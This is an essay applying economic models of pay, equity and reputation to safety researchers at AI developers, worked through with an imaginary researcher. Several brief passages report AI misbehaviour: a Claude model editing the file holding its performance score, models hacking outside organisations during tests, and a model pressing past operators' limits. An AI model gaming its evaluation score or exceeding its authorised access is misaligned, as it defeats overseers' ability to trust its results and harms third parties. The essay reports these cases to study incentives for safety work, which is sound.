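# Reputation and pay as incentives for safety research at AI developers

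## What rewards a safety researcher at an AI developer?

Safety research aims to find, understand or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Much of it takes place at AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies train large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Other staff there do capability work, which makes the systems more able or more profitable. Both groups earn money and acquire a reputation that affects what employers will offer them later. Since the 1970s economists have studied how such rewards change what people do when an employer cannot watch them closely. Their theory bears on a developer's choice between tying pay to safety and relying on the reputation that researchers gain by doing safety work well.

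Safety work is hard to separate from capability work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to customers. A researcher who improves this method is therefore doing both kinds of work.

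### Papers, pre-release tests and accidents that do not happen

Some safety research is published in papers that anyone can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. The researchers built a tool that uses a model's internal activity to list the words it is disposed to produce, now or later. When they asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick a sport silently and then name it, the tool showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby", which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the answer. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the mathematics behind the tool, which averages, over a thousand sample texts,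 how a small change in internal activity shifts later output. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts and released the code, so researchers at other laboratories can rerun the method and form a view of the people who designed it.

Other work stays inside the company. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff audited the model by giving it tasks and looking for misconduct. In one task, they asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that held the score. Outsiders know of this case because the interpretability researchers used it as an example. Usually, the main reader of such a result is whoever decides whether to release the model.

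Some safety work succeeds when nothing happens. When a developer tests how well a model can hack, someone has to make sure that the test machine cannot reach the internet. If she does this properly, the test ends, the log shows no outside connections and nobody has a reason to ask who set it up. Failures make the news, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from the summer of 2026. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in an outside firm's test for giving its Muse model access to the internet, where the model hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations.

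Published papers give a lopsided picture of safety research at AI developers. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 63% of them. The researchers found none on methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. The period they covered ended over two years ago, and their count excludes any work the companies did not publish.

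### Salary, explicit pay, equity and reputation

A researcher's fixed salary does not depend on what she achieves in a given month. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström observed that firms in general keep most employees on fixed pay and use performance pay sparingly.

Explicit pay is pay that a contract or stated rule ties to a measure of performance. Sales commissions and bonuses for finishing a project by a set date are examples. A bonus is safety-linked pay when it rewards a safety outcome or a piece of safety work.

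Equity pay consists of shares, share units or options, which rise in value when the company does. Employees usually gain ownership of them gradually over several years, a process called vesting.

The rewards of a good reputation come later, often from someone other than the current employer. People with what economists call career concerns work well now to raise others' opinion of their ability, and with it their future pay and positions. The idea explains why people on a fixed wage work hard at all. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* traces the informal argument to the economist Eugene Fama and the formal one to a working paper that Holmström wrote in 1982 and published only in 1999. In Holmström's account, nobody knows a new employee's ability at first, including the employee, and employers learn about it from her results.

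### Why hidden effort calls for incentives

An imaginary researcher, Ines, has two weeks to test a model before its release. She reports that she found no serious flaw. Her manager cannot tell whether she searched hard and the model is sound, or whether she ran the standard tests and stopped early. This is a problem of hidden effort, in which the employer sees a result that depends on both effort and luck but does not see the effort. Economists use "effort" loosely here. For Ines, it covers which tests she chooses, whether she follows up an odd result, and whether she presses an unwelcome finding on a manager who has a launch date to meet.

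If the manager could watch everything, the company could pay Ines's salary on condition that she did the work it specified. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, called this a forcing contract. The company cannot use one when it cannot see the work, and a salary alone then gives someone who dislikes the extra work no reason to do it. Her current or future pay has to depend on something that gives information about her effort.

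That remedy has a drawback, which he quantifies with the example of a machine repairman. The repairman's care determines how long the machine will run on average before it breaks, but the owner can see only the running time. Some machines break early however carefully the repairman works, so pay that depends on running time exposes him to bad luck. The owner has to compensate him for that risk and therefore settles for a weaker incentive. In the numerical version, the repairman would supply an effort of 1 if the owner could watch him, but supplies ½ under the best contract based on running time alone.

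Ines's work is similar, since good safety work also shows up as a longer wait before something goes wrong. But her employer has less evidence to judge it by than the machine's owner does. Machines break often enough for an owner to learn from the record, while serious AI accidents have so far been rare, and many people's work bears on each one. The size of an accident may not help either. In his lecture, Holmström considers precautions that change the chance of an accident but not the damage it does. In that case, the fact that an accident happened already contains everything the outcome can reveal about the precaution, so a penalty that grew with the damage would only add risk.

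In theory, if an employee is indifferent to risk, it does no harm that her employer can't observe her effort, because the employer can let her keep the entire gain and bear the entire loss from her work. The company couldn't do this with Ines, because no employee could cover the loss from a serious AI accident.

An employer also has authority over its researchers. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory*, a review of the field, lists the allocation of control as a third remedy, alongside money and career concerns. Anthropic used this authority in late November 2026, when it moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Such an order determines what people work on, but it has much less effect on how hard they look for problems.

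All of this assumes that Ines finds careful testing a burden, and she may not. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do the work for its own sake or for the good it does, is a fifth incentive alongside the four rewards. The models mostly leave it out, but it fits naturally into their cost of effort. Holmström assumes only that effort is costly "at least beyond some base level". A footnote in the 1979 paper considers the extreme case of a worker who doesn't mind effort up to some limit and cannot go past it. Such a worker does everything the employer could want for a fixed wage. If Ines would gladly spend forty hours looking for flaws, she needs no bonus for those hours. She may still need a reason to work a forty-first, or to run the dull tests before the interesting ones.

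It is hard to say how much intrinsic motivation matters at AI developers. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. They nevertheless left values out of their analysis, because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of research topics and thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Both reasons seem sound, but the omission is large. Where intrinsic motivation is strong, bonuses and reputation mainly affect which safety tasks researchers choose.

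### What a court can verify and what colleagues can judge

Pay can depend on a result only if somebody can establish what the result was. A measure is contractible if a third party, in the last resort a court, could verify it. It is observable if informed people can see and judge it but nobody can write an enforceable contract on it. The number of flaws that Ines enters in the company's records is contractible. Whether those flaws matter and whether finding them took any ingenuity are only observable, because her colleagues could judge both in a morning with her report but a court could not.

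*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) models a worker whose action affects both her true contribution to the firm, which she and the firm can see but no court can verify, and a cruder measure that a court can verify. On some days effort raises both, and on others it raises only one. The worker knows which sort of day it is, but the firm does not. If the measure tracked the contribution perfectly, the best bonus would pay the full value of the contribution. Otherwise the firm should pay only a fraction of it, 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the mismatch from day to day. With v at 1, for example, the bonus falls to half. An employer with a poor verifiable measure must therefore choose between a weak bonus and a strong one that often pays for the wrong thing.

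A manager can instead promise a bonus and decide its size by judgement. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. But no court will enforce such a promise, so the firm can claim that the worker did badly and keep the money. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the only restraint is the firm's reputation among workers for keeping its word. A bonus can therefore be based on an observable measure, provided that the employee trusts the employer.

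### A flaw that delays a launch

Suppose now that in her second week Ines finds that the model looks for ways round its operators' limits when it meets an obstacle, and the company postpones the launch by six weeks. In a similar case in September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

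A safety researcher earns the same salary whether she finds a flaw in a model or misses it, and a model with a missed flaw looks exactly like a sound one, at least for a while.

How explicit pay affects Ines depends on the rule. If the company pays a bonus for launching on time, she has just cost herself and her colleagues money. A bonus for each flaw logged pays her as much for this one as for a trivial one, so next month she will be tempted to log trivial ones. A bonus for a year without a serious incident would reward her, but it would equally reward a colleague who tested nothing and was lucky. A court could verify all of these measures, but none of them specifically measures what she did.

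Ines's equity could rise or fall in value. A late launch means lost sales. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" when his company held back models in November. A flaw that customers discovered might have cost the company far more. If Ines must hold her shares for years, bad news that surfaces late still affects her pay, which is why Holmström favours long vesting for executives.

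The bigger problem for an ordinary employee is that the share price is, according to Baker and colleagues, an extremely noisy measure of what lower-level staff contribute. In its first days on the stock market, for example, Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on 19 November 2026 and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. If Ines held one millionth of such a company, her stake would have fallen from $2 million to $1.3 million for reasons that had nothing to do with her. By comparison, if her discovery saved the company 1% of its value, her share of the saving would be $13,000.

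Ines's remaining reward is her reputation. The people who read her report can see that the flaw was serious and that the standard tests had missed it, so they will think better of her. Some of them will have a say in her next promotion or will one day recruit for another company. She gets less credit outside the company, though an interpretability paper would have carried her name. Beaumont's account of the Astra delay, for example, names OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, but mentions the researchers who raised the concerns only as a group.

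Some employees at the leading AI developers fear that executives will put profits before safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. If they are right, a safety researcher's discovery could raise her standing with fellow researchers but lower it with the people who set her pay.

A safety-linked bonus needs a measure that can be written into a contract, and for much of Ines's work no good one exists. Reputation needs less, only an audience that can judge the work and has some influence over her future. Holmström thinks career incentives can be strong enough to make financial ones unnecessary, though they favour the most visible work. The interpretability paper has an audience across the whole field, while a pre-release test has an audience of perhaps a few dozen colleagues. The engineer who correctly sealed off the test machine may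 have no audience at all, and a bonus for her work could be tied only to a year in which nothing went wrong.

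## How does the prospect of a reputation produce effort, and when does it misdirect it?

Managers who don't own the company they run can take things easy at the shareholders' expense. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the labour market can prevent this without any bonus. A manager's results today are evidence of her talent, so they affect the wage her own firm and its rivals will offer her later. If she slacks off, she keeps this year's wage but her later wages fall, a process Fama called "ex post settling up".

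In Fama's formal example, a manager who slacks eventually loses as much in wages as her slacking cost the firm. Talent drifts at random from year to year, and employers set each wage at a weighted average of past results, with older results counting for less. If last year's result has a weight of one half, the year before has a quarter, the year before that an eighth, and so on. A manager whose slacking costs the firm $1,000 then loses $500 from her next wage, $250 from the one after, and $1,000 in all. Fama assumes an interest rate of zero, so the delay doesn't reduce the value of what she repays. The total is the same if she changes jobs, because her new employer sees the same record.

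The argument requires employers to be unsure of her talent and to interpret her record rationally. It also requires the later wage changes to be large enough to match the harm, and Fama admits that stating this condition so generally amounts to assuming the result. The wage changes may be too small if she is about to retire, but they can also be too large. Fama notes that a young economist may gain more in reputation from a good article than the article is worth to its publisher. The same is probably true of a young safety researcher with a well-received paper.

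Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modeled Fama's idea and concluded that it holds only under narrow assumptions.

### A career of three years

In the model, a worker's output in any year is a simple sum:

output = talent + effort + noise

Talent is fixed, and at the start neither the worker nor any employer knows it. Noise is luck, which changes every year. Only the worker sees her effort. Everyone sees her output, but no contract ties pay to it, so employers pay each year's wage in advance. Competition among employers pushes the wage up to the output they expect, which is their current estimate of her talent plus the effort they think she will make.

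A worker paid in advance would make no effort if her career lasted one year, since she would already have the money. She would also make no effort if everyone knew her talent, because a good year would then teach employers nothing new. She works because employers are still unsure how talented she is.

At the end of the year, employers subtract the effort they expected from the output they saw. This leaves talent plus noise, which they use to revise their estimate of talent. The weight they give to the first year's output equals the variance of talent divided by the sum of the variances of talent and noise. If both variances are 1, the first result and the employers' original estimate each have a weight of 1/2. After two years, each of the two results has a weight of 1/3.

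Ines, the imaginary safety researcher, now has a three-year career. Money a year from now is worth 0.9 of money today, and an effort of *a* costs her *a*²/2. One more unit of effort in the first year raises her second wage by 1/2 and her third by 1/3. In the first year, those raises are worth 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.72 to her, which is her reputational incentive. The last unit of effort costs her *a*, so she raises her effort until it reaches 0.72. In the second year, only the third wage remains and her new result will have a weight of 1/3, so her effort is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. In the third year, no later wage depends on her work, so her effort is 0.

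Since each unit of effort adds one unit of output, the efficient level of effort is 1 in every year. First-year effort of 0.72 is 28% below that level, but the gain after subtracting the cost of effort is 0.46, only 8% below the 0.50 that efficient effort would produce. The second year yields about half of the possible gain, and the third yields nothing.

These calculations use a correction from *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018), because one of Holmstrom's printed formulas starts a year too early. The uncorrected formula counts a wage that the worker has already received, and would put Ines's first-year effort at 1.72. Holmstrom's qualitative results still hold after the correction.

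### Why she works although nobody is fooled

Ines works to impress employers even though they subtract the effort they expect of her before judging her talent. Suppose they estimate her talent at 10, expect an effort of 0.72, and pay her 10.72. If she makes that effort, her output is 10.72 on average. They subtract 0.72, so on average their estimate stays at 10 and her effort does not improve her reputation.

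If she makes no effort, her output averages 10. Employers still subtract 0.72, so this year's output suggests a talent of 9.28, and they move their estimate halfway there, to 9.64. She loses 0.36 from her next wage and 0.24 from the one after. Discounted, these losses total 0.52, twice the 0.26 she saved by not working. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race, in which she has to keep up with what employers expect just to avoid looking less talented than she is.

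Ines's effort falls over time because fewer wages lie ahead of her and because a longer record is harder to change. The second reason applies even in a career that never ends. With the same numbers, she would start an endless career with an effort of 1.56, well above the efficient level, because her first result would affect so many later wages. Her effort would drop below 1 in the fourth year and reach 0.53 in the tenth. Holmstrom thinks young people do overwork in this way. He cites a study by Medoff and Abraham that suggested younger workers were more productive, though he did not find its evidence overwhelming.

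Reputation can keep motivating people if their talent keeps changing, because employers then never finish learning about it. In that version of the model, effort settles at β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), where β is the discount factor and μ is the weight employers keep on their old estimate when a new result arrives. If the yearly change in talent has a variance of 1, the same as the variance of luck, Ines's effort settles at 0.85. If the variance is only 0.01, it settles at 0.46. Without discounting (β = 1), effort is fully efficient in both cases, which is Fama's result.

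Methods in AI research go out of date quickly, and skill with current methods may be a poor guide to skill with later ones. If so, experienced safety researchers still have to prove their ability, and concern for their reputations should motivate them for longer than it would in a more settled profession.

Heinsalu shows that an intrinsically motivated worker, one who doesn't mind effort up to some level, will keep supplying that level after the reputational incentive has gone. For other workers, the usual advice is to strengthen bonuses as retirement approaches. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) traces this advice to Gibbons and Murphy.

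### What employers should know about a researcher

More accurate information about a worker's output strengthens her reputational incentive in Holmstrom's model. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, used a model with one period of work and one later wage to show that more information about a worker can also weaken this incentive. With the numbers above, Ines's effort in such a career is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

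Suppose that employers also see her score on a test of pure talent, and that the score is as reliable as a year's output. They then have less to learn from her output, so its weight falls to 1/3 and her effort falls to 0.30. Information about her luck, such as how hard her research problem turned out to be, has the opposite effect. If it removes half the variance of the noise, the weight of her output rises to 2/3 and her effort to 0.60.

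In general, additional information strengthens the incentive if, with output held fixed, more effort makes favorable information about talent more likely, and weakens it if more effort makes it less likely. The talent test therefore weakens the incentive. A high score is good news about talent, but if Ines reached a given output through greater effort, less of it came from talent, and her score is probably lower.

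By Delaney and colleagues' count of papers, interpretability was a fashionable safety agenda and limiting the damage from an untrustworthy AI model was not. When many people work on similar problems, employers can learn from their results how hard those problems are, and so better judge how much luck affected any one result. If this model of reputation carries over to safety research, Ines would have a stronger reason to work hard on the fashionable agenda even if the unfashionable one mattered just as much.

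Information can also make a willing worker hold back. In another example from Dewatripont and colleagues, a worker enjoys operating a machine up to a point, but employers judge her talent by the machine's condition. Hard use wears the machine out, so she runs it less than she would like. A safety team could face the same problem if outsiders judged it by how few flaws its company's models were known to have, because the team would look better if it searched less.

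Vague information sometimes motivates more effort than precise information. Suppose students have a talent of 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and can add 1 to their grade by working. If employers see exact grades, work helps only a student with a talent of 0, whom they mistake for a 1. Students don't know their talent in advance, so the expected gain from working is 1/3. If employers see only whether a student passed, with a pass mark of 1, working puts a student with a talent of 0 in the same category as those with a talent of 5, and the expected gain is 2/3. Students who need an expected gain between those two figures to make working worthwhile will therefore work for a pass but not for a grade. A conference that accepts or rejects papers gives researchers a similar incentive to do enough to be accepted. But the example relies on the large gap between talents of 1 and 5. If talent and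 luck both follow bell curves, exact grades always give the stronger incentive.

### Research that succeeds rarely

Holmstrom's worker produces something every year, but a researcher can work for years without a result. Bonatti and Hörner (2017), in *Career concerns with exponential learning*, model a worker who may or may not have the talent needed for a breakthrough. If she has it, a breakthrough can come at any time, and comes sooner on average if she works harder. A breakthrough proves her talent and raises her pay. Until then, employers can judge her only by how long she has gone without one.

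Suppose that half of all researchers are talented, and that talented researchers make a breakthrough every two years on average if they work as hard as employers expect. After two years without a breakthrough, the chance that Ines is talented has fallen from 50% to 27%. After four years, it is 12%. If employers had believed that she was working twice as productively, their estimate would have fallen to 12% after two years, because a lack of breakthroughs is stronger evidence against someone who was expected to make them more often.

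In this model, effort and wages first rise and then fall while the worker has yet to make the breakthrough. She also works too little in total, and too late, because employers compete for her. Even if she has not succeeded, she might still do so, so rival employers will pay her in the meantime and she loses less by failing. The more they expect her to achieve next year, the more they will pay her then, and the less urgent it is for her to succeed this year. In Holmstrom's model, by contrast, expected effort next year does not affect effort today.

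Bonatti and Hörner find some support in the pay records of managers at a medium-sized American service firm from 1969 to 1988. Real wages rose and then fell for employees in the lowest two grades who had still not been promoted after eight years. They accept that other explanations are possible. Office staff at a service firm also differ greatly from research scientists.

Surprisingly, the worker in the model makes even less effort, and makes it later, if employers can observe it, according to the working-paper version by Bonatti and Hörner. This is probably because employers who saw her do little would not take her lack of success as evidence against her talent. Long-term contracts reduce the problem by moving pay towards the end of the contract and into severance payments, which leads her to make the effort earlier.

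An unfashionable agenda probably fits this model better than Holmstrom's. With few established benchmarks and little earlier work to extend, Ines might have nothing to show for three years, and her colleagues could judge her by that. She would then probably start slowly and give up early, even if the agenda was sound. On a fashionable agenda she could publish smaller results along the way, so a year without results would do her less harm.

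### Reputation without value

Reputation influences which work people choose as well as how hard they work at it. A project's visibility and what it reveals about the researcher matter most to her career, but they may have little to do with the project's value to anyone else.

Holmstrom gives the example of students who work hard for good grades even if nothing they learn makes them more productive. Grades help employers recognise talent, so students have a reason to compete for them. He expects something similar wherever employers give the most talented people the jobs in which talent matters most. Pay then rises more than proportionally with reputation, and workers put more effort into impressing employers than the resulting output justifies. In safety research, a technically impressive paper on a minor problem might do more for Ines's career than a routine check of a dangerous one.

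Career concerns can also make people avoid useful projects. In the second half of his paper, Holmstrom considers a manager who knows which projects are available and proposes at most one of them. Her superiors can check the one she proposes but cannot see the others. Each project tests her talent, some more harshly than others.

Suppose that Ines has an even chance of being talented and can choose between two projects, each with a 50% chance of success. On the first, a talented researcher succeeds 90% of the time and an untalented one 10%. Success would raise her reputation, meaning the estimated probability that she is talented, to 0.90, and failure would lower it to 0.10. On the second, the success rates are 55% and 45%, so her reputation would move to 0.55 or 0.45. Her expected reputation is 0.50 in both cases. If she dislikes risk, she will prefer the second project, no matter how much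 more valuable the first would be to the company. She would most prefer to do neither and make the unverifiable claim that she could find nothing worth trying.

This example depends on her disliking risk, but Holmstrom shows that the problem can be worse if her superiors can't verify a project's chances. A talented manager succeeds with a probability that only she knows, while an untalented one succeeds half the time. Suppose employers assume she will go ahead whenever her private information is favourable. Her reputation, which starts at 0.50, would rise to 0.60 after a success and fall to 0.33 after a failure. If her information is only just favourable, she succeeds about half the time and her reputation will average 0.47, so she does better to turn the project down and stay at 0.50.

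Once employers realise that managers with weak projects don't invest, they will assume that anyone who does invest has a better project, and they will judge a failure more severely. Managers with moderately good projects then drop out as well, and the process continues until nobody invests. A researcher with a promising but unfashionable idea, whose prospects only she can judge, could be discouraged in the same way, though less strongly.

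According to Holmstrom, this caution should disappear when employers pay stars far more than people who are merely good, because the possible gain from a risky project then exceeds the possible loss. Someone who knows she is better than her reputation will also welcome a harsh test. So high pay for a few famous researchers might encourage others to take up unusual agendas, though it would also encourage them to show off.

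A manager's existing reputation also affects which risks they take. *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002) models managers who learn on the job whether they can tell a good project from a bad one, while employers have to infer it. Managers with a poor reputation invest too readily, those with a middling one are too cautious, and those with a sufficiently good one choose efficiently. Making pay depend on results corrects only part of the distortion, and a firm may have to pay managers generously after a failure so that they will take the right risks. By this reasoning, a researcher with a secure reputation is the best person to take up an unfashionable safety agenda, and one with a middling reputation is the least likely to try it.

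### Following the crowd

Researchers may also choose a project because others have chosen it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained how concern for reputation can lead a manager to copy others against her own judgement. Their explanation assumes that talented people tend to see the same evidence. Employers then take agreement as a sign of talent, and they blame a manager less for a mistake that others also made.

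A made-up example shows how strong this can be. One of two safety agendas will turn out to be right, and at first each is equally likely. Half of all researchers are talented. A talented researcher reads the early evidence correctly three times in four, and an untalented one half the time. A colleague of Ines's has publicly chosen the first agenda based on his own reading of the evidence. Her reading favours the second, and she doesn't know whether she or her colleague is talented. The table gives the probability that employers will later assign to her being talented, if they assume she followed her own reading.

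| Ines's choice | Talented researchers all read the evidence the same way | Talented researchers make independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same as her colleague's, and right | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Same as her colleague's, and wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Different, and right | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Different, and wrong | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If talented researchers all read the evidence the same way, being wrong with her colleague is as good for Ines's reputation as being right alone. Any disagreement proves that at least one of them is untalented, and employers will partly suspect her even if she turns out to be right. Her evidence and his cancel out, so she considers the two agendas equally likely to be right. Her reputation will average 0.57 if she chooses the same agenda as he does and 0.33 if she does not.

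She therefore joins him whatever her own evidence suggests. Once employers expect this, they can no longer learn anything about her from her choice, but choosing differently would still hurt her. An outsider might see two researchers working on the same agenda and take this for a consensus, although only one person's judgement went into it.

If talented researchers make independent mistakes, Ines cannot protect her reputation by copying a colleague, because employers will judge her only on whether she was right. She might still follow him if she thought his evidence was better than hers, which would be a sensible use of information.

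It is a matter of judgement which case is closer to safety research. Researchers at the leading developers read many of the same papers and study similar models, so even the best of them probably share some blind spots. That would push researchers towards the fashionable agenda more than its merits justify. This pressure should be weaker where colleagues can examine the reasoning behind a choice, because Ines could then show that she had good reasons for choosing the unfashionable agenda even if it failed.

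## How large should a bonus be when reputation already rewards the same work?

In Holmstrom's model, Ines has only her reputation to work for, because no contract ties her pay to her output. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1992) lets employers add a bonus, so each year's wage is a salary plus a share of that year's output, which everyone can measure. The paper also assumes that workers dislike risk.

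If Ines produces a little more this year, she receives a larger bonus now and employers think better of her later. Her effort depends only on the sum of these two incentives. An employer should therefore decide how large the total incentive ought to be, subtract what her reputation already provides, and pay the rest as a bonus.

For a worker with no reputation to think of, the right bonus depends on the ordinary trade-off between effort and risk. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, gives the standard formula. If an effort of *a* costs the worker *a*²/2, the best bonus rate is

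b = 1/(1 + r × variance of output)

where r measures how much she dislikes risk. With r at 0.5 and a variance of 2, the rate is 0.50, so she keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar.

### A career of two years

Suppose Ines will work for two years. The variances of talent and luck are both 1, *r* is 0.5, effort costs *a*²/2 as before, and money next year is worth as much as money today.

In the second year, the bonus has to supply the whole incentive because no later wage depends on her work. Employers have seen one result by then, which has cut the variance of her talent from 1 to 1/2. Her output therefore has a variance of 1.5, and the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.57.

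The rate for the first year has three terms:

b₁ = 1/(1 + r(V + N)) − β(1 − b₂)w − rβb₂V/(1 + r(V + N))

V is the variance of talent at the start, N is the variance of luck, β is the discount factor, b₂ is the second-year bonus rate, and w is the weight that employers give to Ines's first result when they judge her talent. With her numbers, the bonus rate is 0.500 − 0.214 − 0.143 = 0.143.

The first term is the rate that an untested worker would get if she had only one year to work, and it reflects the ordinary trade-off against risk.

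The second term subtracts her reputational incentive. One more unit of output today raises employers' estimate of her talent by 1/2, but only part of her second-year pay depends on that estimate. Her second-year bonus will be 57% of what she actually produces, regardless of what employers expected. Her second-year salary will be the other 43% of what they expect her to produce, so one more unit of output today raises that salary by 0.43 × 1/2 = 0.214.

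The third term insures her against turning out to be untalented. If her talent is low, her bonuses will probably be small in both years, and losses that tend to come together are harder to bear than unrelated ones. A smaller first-year bonus makes less of her pay depend on a talent that nobody knows yet.

Her total incentive in the first year is 0.143 from the bonus plus 0.214 from reputation, or 0.357, which is also her effort. Reputation supplies 60% of the total. Gibbons describes the bonus as rising over a career to keep the total roughly constant, but here the total rises too, from 0.36 to 0.57, because by the second year less remains to be learned about her talent and she has less risk to be insured against.

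*On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages* (Camargo, Lange and Pastorino, 2022) develops a broader model that includes this one as a special case. Its formula gives the same first-year rate, 0.143, but splits it as 0.500 − 0.107 − 0.250. It subtracts less for reputation and more for insurance than this model does, because a salary that moves with Ines's reputation exposes her to risk.

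### When one reward replaces the other

As long as reputation and the bonus reward the same measured output, each can replace the other unit for unit. If Ines's reputational incentive were 0.10 higher, her employer could cut the bonus rate from 0.143 to 0.043 and she would work exactly as hard.

In this model, reputation puts a researcher's income at risk, just as a bonus does. An unlucky year lowers both her later salary and her bonus, and she dislikes the two losses equally.

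Bonuses can also weaken the reputational incentive. The larger next year's bonus, the less of next year's pay depends on what employers think of a researcher today. If workers don't mind risk at all, Camargo and colleagues show that the bonus rate is 1 in every year. Salaries then no longer depend on reputation, and the reputational incentive disappears.

Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that the substitution depends on the employer being able to tie pay, by contract, to a measure of everything it values. With such a measure, the employer can let the worker divide her time as she sees fit. When an important part of the job is unmeasured, a bonus also affects which part she focuses on.

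Even in a job with a single task, reputation may not simply replace part of the bonus. *Career-risk concerns, information effort, and optimal pay-for-performance sensitivity* considers managers who also put effort into influencing what others know about their ability, and who dislike both a low reputation and an unstable one. Under those assumptions, a stronger concern for reputation replaces less of the bonus than it otherwise would, and can even make a larger bonus optimal. Safety researchers who spend time giving talks and explaining their results to other teams may be in a similar position.

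### Do employers pay this way?

Gibbons and Murphy tested their model on chief executives. If boards follow the model, an executive's pay should track the company's stock-market performance most closely near retirement, when she has little career left to protect. They found support for this in data on pay and stock returns. Gibbons cites similar evidence from Gompers and Lerner on venture capitalists. Rosen (1990), in *Contracts and the Market for Executives*, also expected rewards to depend more on current performance as careers shorten, and thought the available evidence supported this.

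The evidence is about whether bonus rates rise or fall over a career, and it does little to confirm their size. Gibbons reports an estimate by Jensen and Murphy that the head of a typical large American company gained at most $3 for each $1,000 she added to its value, a rate of 0.003. Jensen and Murphy considered this too small to matter economically. Haubrich replied that the standard trade-off between incentives and risk could produce a rate that low. This is possible because the value of a large company varies so much.

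Barro and Barro found that, among the heads of large commercial banks between 1982 and 1987, pay became less sensitive to performance as experience increased. This seems to contradict the model, but I would not treat it as a clear refutation, because a new executive's raise after a good year may be a bonus or may reflect the board's higher opinion of her. Boards revise their opinions most when an executive is new, so total pay could look most sensitive early on even while the bonus rate was rising with experience.

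Camargo and colleagues raise a harder problem, because they studied ordinary managers. Their data cover 5,364 men in supervisory jobs between 1981 and 1988 at the American service firm whose pay records Bonatti and Hörner used. Bonuses made up only about 4% of pay. As the men gained experience, that share rose and then fell to about a third of its peak, whereas Gibbons and Murphy's model implies that it should have kept rising. Data from a second firm and from national surveys showed the same pattern. However, Camargo and colleagues infer the bonus rate from the share of bonuses in pay, which is valid only if bonuses are proportional to output and firms just break even.

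The firm seemed to use both kinds of reward. In a year when a man received the top performance rating, his bonus was about $2,150 higher than in his other years and his base pay was about $2,380 higher, in 1988 dollars. The higher bonus looks like explicit pay for performance, and the higher base pay suggests that the firm had raised its opinion of him.

Camargo and colleagues explain the hump by adding skills to the model. If people learn by doing, effort early in a career also raises their output for years afterwards, which gives firms a reason to encourage it with bonuses. That reason weakens as retirement approaches. They also estimate that the reputational incentive was small, and that bonuses were small mainly because workers wanted insurance against uncertainty about their own ability. An AI developer that pays its safety researchers small bonuses may therefore not be relying on reputation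 to motivate them. Still, a researcher whose papers are read across the field probably has more to gain from a reputation than a supervisor at a service firm did.

### Researchers who expect a short career

Gibbons and Murphy considered careers that end in retirement, but a researcher might also expect hers to end because AI systems will soon do her work. Applying their model to her is an inference, but a direct one, because the model depends only on how many years of pay remain. The table extends the example to careers of different lengths, with everything else unchanged.

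| Years Ines expects to work | First-year bonus rate | Reputational incentive | Total incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With three years ahead of her, Ines's reputation gives her more incentive than is good for her, given how much of her future pay depends on one uncertain talent. Under the model, her bonus should then be negative, which means paying her less after a good year. Camargo and colleagues consider this prediction contrary to the facts. An employer that ruled out negative bonuses would pay no bonus in the first year and rely on reputation alone to motivate her.

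If the researcher's career shrinks from two years to one, her bonus rate should rise from 0.14 to 0.50. Of that increase, 0.21 replaces the lost reputational incentive. Another 0.14 is added because she no longer has a second year's bonus at risk and needs less insurance.

Now suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that an AI system will take over her job after the first year. If she counts next year's pay at half its value, the best first-year rate is 0.32. This is a rough estimate because it ignores the extra risk of losing the job.

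Ines's effort depends on how long she herself expects to work. If she expects to work for one year and her employer assumes two, the employer will offer a bonus rate of 0.14 and expect reputation to provide the rest of her incentive. Reputation will provide none, so her effort will be 0.14 instead of 0.36. A developer could make this mistake if its managers assumed that researchers would have ordinary careers but the researchers themselves did not expect to.

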